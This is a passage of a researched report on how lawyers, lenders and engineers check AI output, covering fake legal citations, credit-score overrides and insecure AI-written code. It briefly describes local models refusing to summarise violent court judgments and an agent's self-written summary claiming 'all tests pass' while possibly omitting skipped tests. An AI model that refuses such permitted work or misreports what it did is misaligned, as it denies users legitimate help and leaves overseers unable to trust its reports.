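Almost all the experiments described here involve diagnosis from images, where a clinician can re-examine the image. Treatment decisions may be harder to check. Nicolson and colleagues cite one study in which explanations of incorrect predictions led clinicians to choose worse antidepressant treatments. They also cite research on prescribing in which clinicians' ratings of how useful an explanation was were unrelated to how much it influenced their prescribing.

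## Lawyers and the checking of cited sources

A clinician who doubts a heat map can do little except look at the X-ray again. A lawyer who doubts an answer about the law has more to go on, because the usual explanation in legal work is a citation, a reference to a judgment, statute or rule that the lawyer can read. Checking a citation takes three steps:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say what the answer claims?
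3. Does it support the point at issue, in this court and at this date?

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer that passes the first two steps but fails the third. Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, answered a question about abortion law by applying the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned and that does describe the *Casey* test. But the US Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the answer was wrong. The tool also showed a symbol beside *Reynolds* indicating that the case was still good law. A lawyer who opened the link and found the passage might well have checked no further.

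A missing citation can also hide an error. The researchers noticed that Westlaw's AI tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, it omitted citations for the claims most likely to be false.

### Bad citations in court filings

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for the judgments, they submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to send letters to their client and to each judge named on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them less for the first mistake than for standing by it.

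Damien Charlotin of the French business school HEC Paris began that public database in April 2025. It lists court decisions about AI "hallucinations", meaning content that a model has made up. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported that it had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). A separate British list, described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October.

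Some citation errors are less obvious than an invented case. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) found that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Looking up the case name would not have caught those errors.

The people caught were most often using chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), but some used legal research products. Demir cites an October 2026 federal case in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool for points of law without checking them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases often told courts they hadn't known AI could make things up, or had thought it was a curated database like Westlaw. Others have blamed lack of time.

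Penalties vary a good deal. A self-represented litigant in Maine had a complaint dismissed and had to pay the other side's legal fees. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 in costs.

### Why the count gives no error rate

Charlotin includes a case if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and generally leaves out mere allegations. The database therefore misses every bad citation that nobody noticed, that opposing counsel pointed out privately, or that a judge ignored. The number of recorded cases is roughly:

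AI-assisted filings × share with a bad citation × share that a court notices and writes about × share that Charlotin finds

Nobody knows any of the four factors. The database has 1,273 cases for the first nine months of 2026. If people made 10 million AI-assisted filings in that time and the database includes half of the bad ones, about 0.03% were bad. If they made 100,000 and the database includes one in ten of the bad ones, about 13% were bad.

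The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but only about 710 decisions seem to date from that period, so he must have added roughly 170 older ones.

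Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give a reason to doubt that models improve steadily. They had eight versions of ChatGPT's default model draft documents from the same 92 prompts, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that matched no real case, or carried the wrong case name, fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. With GPT-5.1, from late 2025, it was 6.57%. If errors are independent, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one of these errors is:

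1 − (1 − 0.0657)^20 ≈ 74%

It is 22% at GPT-4o's best rate. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which take longer to verify. But the study ends with GPT-5.1, so it can't show whether the models people used in the second half of 2026 do better.

### Tests of research tools that link to sources

Legal publishers use retrieval to try to stop their AI tools from inventing material. The software first searches a database of legal documents, then gives the results to a language model, which writes an answer with links to those documents. In 2024 LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

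Magesh and colleagues asked three such tools 202 questions and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals, irrelevant replies, and correct statements with no citation as incomplete. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete |
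|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a full answer to most questions, largely because it searched only practice guides written by the publisher's own lawyers. Nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinated, so a lawyer would have been wrong to take its frequent refusals as a sign that its other answers were reliable.

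Many of the errors were hard to spot. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court decided. Elsewhere it presented a defendant's announcement as the court's view. A lawyer has to read the judgment to notice either mistake.

Trick questions don't explain these results. The tools were most accurate on questions that contained a false premise, and less accurate on the kinds of question that lawyers ask in practice. The marking was strict, though. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, which counted against Westlaw's tool because its answers were the longest. The products have also changed since the test. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, released CoCounsel that August, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*

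In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three smaller legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on 210 research questions. LawNext (2025) reported that the legal tools scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 71%. For the quality of their sources, the legal tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%, so ChatGPT's answers were about as likely to be right but harder to verify. Lawyers still did better on about a third of the question types, particularly those that required reconciling conflicting authorities. When the legal tools could not find the right documents, they generally said so and explained why the available sources were not enough.

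Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two companies that dominate the market, did not take part in the Vals evaluation, so the results do not cover their products. The results also cannot be used to measure progress since 2024, because the scoring differed. Vals scored accuracy and sources separately, so a correct answer with an irrelevant citation could count as accurate, whereas Magesh and colleagues would have counted it as hallucinated.

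Demir's experiment from October 2026 tests what language models do when the right answer is missing. Each of its 5,314 items is a passage from a US judgment that cites an earlier case, with the description of what that case decided removed. The model has to pick the right description from a list or choose "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct. The six models tested picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those items, depending on the model. All six were small or inexpensive models running with little or no reasoning, so the leading models might do better.

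Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong description in 30% of the items with no right answer, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the items that had one. The language models wrongly chose "none" in less than 8% of those items. For a lawyer, an unnecessary "none" means another search, while a wrong pick can end up in a brief. When the best language model's answer was accepted only if a decision model agreed, its wrong citations fell by half, but more items went to a person.

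Software can also do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents look for them. An agent running GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false. The proportion of false warnings would be higher in an ordinary brief, which would contain fewer errors. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its warnings were correct.

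Even confirming that a cited case exists can require access to legal databases. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of US judgments, apparently because it treated a case's absence from the collection as proof that the case was invented. People without a Westlaw or LexisNexis subscription could easily make the same mistake, and most self-represented litigants don't have one.

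### Trials with law students

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tool grounded in sources improves legal work. They gave 127 law students six realistic assignments, such as writing a client email or analysing a complaint. Each student did two without AI, two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, and two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering but was not connected to a legal database. The researchers randomised which tool went with which assignment, according to Law Quadrangle (2025).

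| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, in four of six assignments | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, in five of six assignments | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in finished work | 3 | 11 |

The work improved mainly because the writing was clearer, better organised and more professional, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. LawNext (2025) noted in an earlier article that the evidence was mixed on whether either tool made the work more accurate. A supervising partner could therefore receive a much better written memo that is no more reliable.

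Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, which is encouraging for tools that link to sources, but the numbers are small. If both tools were equally prone to hallucination, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would occur about 6% of the time. The researchers counted only the hallucinations left in the finished work, so it is unclear whether Vincent AI produced fewer or its links helped students catch them. The two tools also used different models, so the links may not explain the difference at all.

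Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes the design of a 2026 University of Minnesota trial on how early help from AI affects what students learn. About 100 students wrote a memo summarising a set of legal materials, half of them with AI. All then worked without AI, answering questions on the materials and writing a second memo that applied them to a new problem. Finally, they revised the second memo with AI. Using AI on the first memo did not impair later comprehension, which matters for checking because a lawyer has to understand the law to notice a source that doesn't fit.

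TaxProf Blog reported that AI also tended to improve weak drafts and worsen excellent ones. Some of that pattern could appear even if AI had no effect, because a draft that gets an unusually high mark will often get a lower one next time. If the effect is real, the strongest lawyers have the most to lose by accepting a tool's revisions without reading them closely.

### What courts and professional bodies require

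Courts and bar associations have mostly responded by holding the person who signs a filing responsible for its citations. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would require signers to state that their citations, quotations and descriptions of holdings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a similar change to another state's court rules, which requires filings to include verification that authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

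None of this requires a lawyer to explain how the tool reached its answer, so a lawyer may use a completely opaque model provided that the authorities are sound. But rules worded this way focus on the first two steps. *Reynolds* would pass both, because it exists and a lawyer could cite it accurately for its description of *Casey*. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is not enough, because an authority's weight also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings. Lawyers' general duties of competence and honesty towards the court cover those points, but a checklist based on the new wording might not.

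In one recent case, a lawyer who learned that a brief contained invented quotations deleted the quotation marks without checking the cases, and did not fix the brief's mistaken description of them. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. The firm already had rules on AI, and over 200 of its staff had gone through training. The lawyer had to pay $2,500, but the firm itself received no penalty. In June 2026, Masnick reported that a correction by lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation contained more fake cases.

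Such cases show that rules and training sometimes fail, but not how often they work. Liu and colleagues quote courts that raised penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Recorded cases fell during 2026, possibly because duties have begun to change behaviour, but tools also improved over that period, and most of the people caught are not lawyers and may never have read a bar association's guidance. A proper test would check every citation, including unchallenged ones, in random samples of filings from the same courts before and after a new rule.

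### Whether lawyers give up on the tools

The use of AI in law firms is growing. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI tools, says in Ju's article *Trusted legal AI tools to power research, drafting, and analysis* that 41% of law firms used generative AI in 2026, up from 28% a year earlier. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students whom firms employ for the summer, used AI at work, up from 80%.

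Rising user totals can conceal abandonment, because a lawyer who has stopped using AI for case law but still drafts emails with it counts as a user. Charlotin's database records what went wrong in a filing, but not what the lawyer did afterwards. The tool tests involved no users, and the student trials assigned the tools. None of these sources provides evidence on whether lawyers abandon a tool after it invents a case, or after it refuses to summarise a violent criminal judgment, as some locally run models do. Liu and colleagues warn that self-represented litigants may eventually give up on AI if they face heavy penalties and have no reliable way to check its citations, but they did not measure this.

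## Financial analysts, lenders and the overriding of scores

A lawyer can check a cited judgment by reading it before filing a brief, but a lender has no similar way to check a credit score before deciding on a loan. The lender finds out whether the score was accurate only months later, when the borrower repays or doesn't, and may never find out after refusing a loan.

Lenders usually receive a score with a recommendation they have some freedom to depart from. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes Credit2B, a service that helps suppliers decide how much credit to give business customers. A neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100, and the service turns the score into a recommended credit line. Some suppliers' staff had to follow the recommendation strictly, while others could deviate a little or with a manager's approval. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen,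 Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese lender where an AI model recommends whether to approve a loan and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes, decides, and records the reasons.

Some tools also explain the score. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compares four types of explanation for loan applications: similar applicants, a rule, changes to the application that would reverse the prediction, and how much each factor contributed.

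### What a list of factors shows

Suppose a supplier uses an AI tool to score firms and refuses credit to those below 65, and a small manufacturer scores 50. The tool explains the score by listing the factors that made it differ from the average firm's.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Average firm | 70 |
| Cash balance | +6 |
| Sales growth | +3 |
| Short trading history | −9 |
| Late payments | −10 |
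| High debt | −10 |
| Score | 50 |

A lender can turn the factors that lowered the score most into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "late payments to other suppliers".

The lender can check the items on the list. The late payments might belong to another company with a similar name, or the trading history might be short only because the owner re-registered an old business. With only a score of 50, the lender would not know that either fact mattered.

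But the list can't show that 50 is the right score. The contributions add up to the score because the method defines them that way, so they would also add up for a badly trained model. The list leaves out anything that wasn't an input to the model, such as a large contract the firm signed last week. It also doesn't show whether nine points is a fair penalty for a short history. To judge that, the lender needs records of how similar firms later paid.

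The list can also mislead a lender about how much correcting a mistake would change the score. Suppose the model takes off 20 points when a firm has both late payments and high debt, and nothing when it has only one of them. A common method, based on Shapley values, adds the factors in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Late payments change nothing if they are added before debt and lower the score by 20 if they are added after it, so they are listed at −10, as is debt. A lender who crosses out the mistaken late payments would therefore expect a score of 60, still a refusal, but rerunning the model would give 70, an approval.

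*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), which uses credit scoring as its example, warns that explanations can differ even when the data and the model stay the same. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) argues, based on a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, that an explanation can draw attention to the one factor that conflicts with a person's beliefs and away from other factors that matter.

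### When lenders' overrides helped

Costello and colleagues tested the effect of giving lenders more freedom to depart from a score. At the end of November 2018, about half of 428 suppliers using Credit2B were randomly chosen to receive a slider for moving the recommended credit line up or down. They were instructed to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other suppliers saw no change in Credit2B.

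Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more in the slider group than in the other group. Any overdue payment counted as a default, so the figure includes short delays as well as real losses. The gain came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts, for which the model probably had the least information. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that were on social media.

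When suppliers were competing for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment results. They may have accepted more risk to win business, since their orders grew far more than the other group's. The score predicts only whether a customer will pay on time, so an override that looks like a mistake by that measure could still have been a good commercial decision. The researchers didn't register these subgroups in advance, and two months is a short time to judge a loan portfolio.

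Neither group saw the reasons for a score, so the experiment suggests that lenders can improve on an opaque score if they have information the model lacks.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. On average the officers added profit worth about 0.2% of the amount lent, but they reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

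Much of the average gain came from lending more. The officers' loans were 27% larger than the AI recommended and earned an estimated 9% more profit. This estimate assumes that borrowers, including those the AI would have refused, would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms, which may overstate the officers' advantage. The AI had advised against 61% of these loans, but the share of its refusals that officers overturned is unknown because the company could not keep records of rejected applications.

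Officers did better when their notes contained information the AI was unlikely to have, such as a son's willingness to help repay the loan or the background to a lawsuit. Such notes were associated with an extra 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of profit. Officers did worse with borrowers from their own home town and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse at peak hours and around national holidays, which the researchers attribute to fatigue.

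In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans. After that, personal ties and pressure to approve loans did less harm and outside information helped more, but the losses associated with fatigue grew. The change seems to have improved officers' motives without increasing the attention they had available.

The difficulty of a case doesn't by itself justify overriding a model. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on risky and complex ones.

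### Whether reasons lead to better overrides

Two field experiments varied whether loan evaluators saw the model's reasons. *1 + 1 > 2?* describes the first, at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators there worked with either 12 items of information about each applicant, such as income and home ownership, or those 12 plus 60 more, including online shopping and phone use.

*Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) reports that nearly 12.8% of a company's loans defaulted before it introduced AI. With a larger set of information, the default rate was 10.6% for evaluators alone, 5.2% for the AI alone, and 3.1% for evaluators who also had the AI's explanations. Evaluators outperformed the AI only when they had both the extra information and the explanations.

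The explanations seem to have worked because evaluators could compare them with a detailed file. The AI had relied heavily on online gaming, which favoured men. Evaluators who reconsidered its decisions tended to reduce that bias.

*The Power of Disagreement* reports the second experiment, which also varied the amount of information and access to the model's reasons. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that showing the reasons made overrides more selective without substantially increasing their number. Evaluators were more likely to override the model when its reasons seemed to contradict each other, and those overrides were more likely to be right. They saved some good applicants from rejection without significantly increasing risky approvals, although too much disagreement made decisions worse.

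These results are more encouraging than those of most experiments with clinicians, and they come from professionals making real loans. However, both experiments concern loan applications, and a model that is wrong for reasons that look consistent would not show the contradiction between factors that can signal an error.

Lenders may also choose not to see explanations for an AI's scores. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers allocating real $10,000 loans. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to avoid explanations, especially when told that the explanations could involve race and gender.

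In another experiment, Chan asked what people would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap had caused a "high risk" label. Participants then learned that the applicant had spent the gap studying full time. This made the explanation more valuable, because anyone who knows that a gap is harmless needs to know whether the model penalised it, but their offers fell by 25.6%. Offers rose only when the researchers explained this reasoning to participants. The participants were playing a role, so professional lenders might value explanations differently.

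### Giving up on a model after it errs

Some people stop using a model after it makes a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

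An analyst's own experience is a poor basis for choosing between their judgment and a model's. If the analyst is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, and their errors are independent, the analyst will still beat the model in about 22% of runs of ten forecasts. The analyst may remember such a run as proof that the model is no good.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had people choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's, with money at stake. People were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Credit2B's slider gave lenders similar control, but Costello and colleagues measured how the loans performed, not whether the lenders became more loyal to the service.

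There is less direct evidence of algorithm aversion among finance professionals. One loan officer told Chen and colleagues that "we have better judgement than the model". When officers asked borrowers for hard data that the AI had already processed, the researchers took this as a sign of aversion. Officers added less profit in those cases. But asking again could also be a reasonable way to check the AI's data, so this measure may count verification as under-reliance.

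### Analysts and language models

A language model that gathers material for an analyst may not produce a single score to override. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied FactSet, a financial data service that added such a tool in December 2023. Analysts could ask it questions in ordinary language and trace the answers to FactSet's data. The researchers compared reports that cited FactSet with other reports, before and after the launch, using 46,853 report-company pairs.

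After the launch, reports citing FactSet used 26% more distinct sources, covered 24% more topics and were more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts'. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complex portfolios, had small teams or revised several companies' forecasts on the same day. A machine-learning model given the same observable information showed no such decline, so it is probable that the information was sound and that the busy analysts had too little time to work through it.

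Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts used the AI tool, so something else may explain part of the difference. If their interpretation is right, traceable sources are of little help to analysts who have no time to check them. Xue and colleagues also cite a survey in which 58% of professional analysts were reluctant to adopt generative AI in their research. Only 9% said it improved their forecasts, while 55% were concerned about accuracy or bias.

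A written rationale may be quicker to read than a set of sources, but it is weak evidence that a recommendation is right. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo recommended aggressive portfolios and GPT-4o recommended conservative ones. Some participants also saw a paragraph explaining why the recommended portfolio struck a suitable balance. Someone who read only one of these paragraphs would not have known that another model had justified quite different advice.

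The tools in these finance studies all gave an answer, so the studies don't show what an analyst or compliance officer does when an assistant refuses a question about an investment or hedges so much that the answer is useless. The closest evidence comes from the online experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, in which people confident of their financial skill accepted more advice from an adviser that had sometimes given no advice.

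### Reasons owed to the applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants an adverse action notice that states the specific reasons or explains how to obtain them. In guidance on how this duty applies to AI, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons (*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, 2022). The bureau later added that ticking a reason on its sample form is not enough if it doesn't reflect the actual reason (*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, 2023).

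The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. A circular only interprets the law, so the Act's duty to give reasons remained in place. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that a 2026 rule also removed the disparate impact standard from Regulation B, which had been used to challenge lending practices because of their discriminatory effects. That standard is separate from the duty to give reasons.

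In the European Union, the leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). According to a summary by IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can tell which personal data it used.

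Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that a company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* notes that a company that invokes business secrecy may still have to give the protected information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

A reason that meets these duties may still not help a lender catch a mistake. If the manufacturer in the earlier example received a notice citing late payments, the owner could see at once that the payments belonged to another company. The loan officer would not know this, but could check how similar borrowers had repaid their loans. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) proposes showing loan officers earlier customers with similar profiles, along with their repayment records.

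An adverse action notice comes after the decision and covers what counted against the applicant. Suppose a model gave a firm 20 points too many for cash that the firm had borrowed for a week. The firm would get the loan, and no notice would go out. To catch the mistake before approving the loan, the lender would have to examine the factors that raised the score.

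## Engineers and the testing of generated work

A programmer who asks an AI tool for code can run it and often see within seconds whether it works, while a lender may wait months to learn whether a credit score was right. A test gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected answer. The programmer doesn't need to know how the tool produced the code, so opacity matters less here than in medicine or lending. Engineers in other fields have partial equivalents, such as simulating a circuit or loading a prototype until it breaks.

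A passed test shows only that the code works for the input tested. Someone still has to know the right answer in advance and think of the cases worth testing.

### Code that works and is insecure

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked 47 people, 33 of whom had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, to solve security-related programming tasks. One task was to write a function that opens a file the user names only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". The assistant often produced code that only checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". The table shows how such code would handle four requests.

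| Requested path | Should it open? | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | Yes | Opens it |
| /home/anna/notes.txt | No | Refuses |
| /safedir/../home/anna/notes.txt | No | Opens it |
| /safedir/shortcut, a link to Anna's notes | No | Opens it |

In a path, ".." means "go up one folder", so the third request leaves the safe folder and reaches Anna's notes. A programmer who tests only the first two requests will see a function that works. Secure code resolves the path before checking whether the location it leads to is allowed.

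On this task, four of the 33 participants with the assistant wrote secure code (12%), compared with four of the 14 without it (29%). On a database task, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code that let attackers insert their own database commands, compared with 7% of the others. Participants with the assistant still tended to believe their answers were more secure. One of them, working on a task about digital signatures, wrote tests, saw the code pass and submitted an insecure answer.

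Most participants in the experiment by Perry and colleagues were students, and the model they used is now very old. After the researchers adjusted for experience and security training, the difference across all the tasks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes another early experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, in which programmers using AI suggestions introduced only 10% more security bugs into C code. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their C task.

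Later comparisons are more favorable to AI. They involve coding agents, which carry out whole tasks by editing files and running commands. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 33,596 code changes proposed by five commercial agents and 4,027 proposed by people in the same projects. On several measures of code quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used fuzz testing, which feeds programs random input, to compare AI-written programs with release-quality programs written by people. The AI-written programs failed less often. Fuzz testing mainly catches crashes and freezes, though, and the file function would neither crash nor freeze when it opened Anna's notes.

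Programmers also increasingly ask AI to write the tests. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 58% of developers used AI to write or improve tests (Ardan Labs, *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust*, 2026). An assistant that overlooks ".." when it writes the function may well overlook it again when it writes the tests, so passing them is weaker evidence that the code works than passing tests somebody else designed.

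### How much developers use, trust and read

The share of survey respondents on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the site's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). It was 83% in 2026, but Our World in Data points out that the question changed that year and that respondents are not a random sample of developers.

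Trust is harder to track. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reported that 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI output in 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that 87% had some level of trust, compared with 31% the year before. New answer options probably account for much of that increase. The 87% includes 48% of respondents who trust AI output when they can easily verify it and 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. Only 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

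Evidence on how much AI-written code goes unread comes mainly from developers' own reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. When reviewing, 56% inspected diffs, which list the exact lines that changed, and 38% relied on automated tests. Half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. The respondents were volunteers, and they may have overstated how carefully they read.

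Engineers read less of the code partly because there is so much of it, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 300 lines an hour, a colleague would need 33 to 67 hours to review one week's output.

Experienced developers have partly replaced reading generated code with other ways of controlling their agents' work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports on 13 observed working sessions and a survey of 99 developers. The developers planned the work with their agents, supervised them closely and gave them only a few tasks at a time, but did not always read the resulting code. They also kept agents away from complex tasks, so this kind of control may be less adequate for developers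 who now delegate those tasks too.

Code that nobody has read can cause trouble later even if it is correct. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a 2026 experiment in which people who used coding agents got help completing an initial task but understood the code less well. When they had to extend the program without the agent, they lost most of their advantage.

Checking also uses some of the time that AI saves. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from GitHub Copilot, and a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. Those results come from older tools, but in a 2026 survey by the software company Atlassian, only 26% of developers said AI saved them ten or more hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier, according to InfoQ's *Developers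 Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The survey doesn't show that checking caused the fall.

### Actions that leave no trace in the code

A coding agent can do damage that neither testing nor carefully reading the code would reveal. It might open a file of passwords or delete a database while producing a correct function. Many agents therefore ask for permission before certain actions.

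Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without looking closely. Of the respondents, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among those who read code carefully and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without looking closely, so requests from the agents that do the most may get the least attention.

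Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Among developers aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey didn't measure how often developers approved something harmful, and some may have learned which requests are safe to approve quickly.

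### When the summary becomes the explanation

Agents now work long enough that supervising every step would defeat the purpose of using them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for its own employees.

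Suppose the network engineer from the earlier examples asks an agent to close the security gap an attacker used, and the agent doesn't refuse. Four hours later it has run 600 commands, changed 2,000 lines and written a ten-line summary that ends with "all tests pass". The engineer could read the command log or the changed lines, but will probably start with the summary and may stop there. The engineer then relies on the summary to learn what the agent did and why, and to decide which parts to check more closely.

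The agent also writes that summary. If the agent skipped a test or tried something nine times before it worked, the engineer may learn this only if the summary includes it. Tests can catch errors in the code, but there is usually no automatic check for omissions from the summary.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the models' results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after an adjustment for Sol's slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

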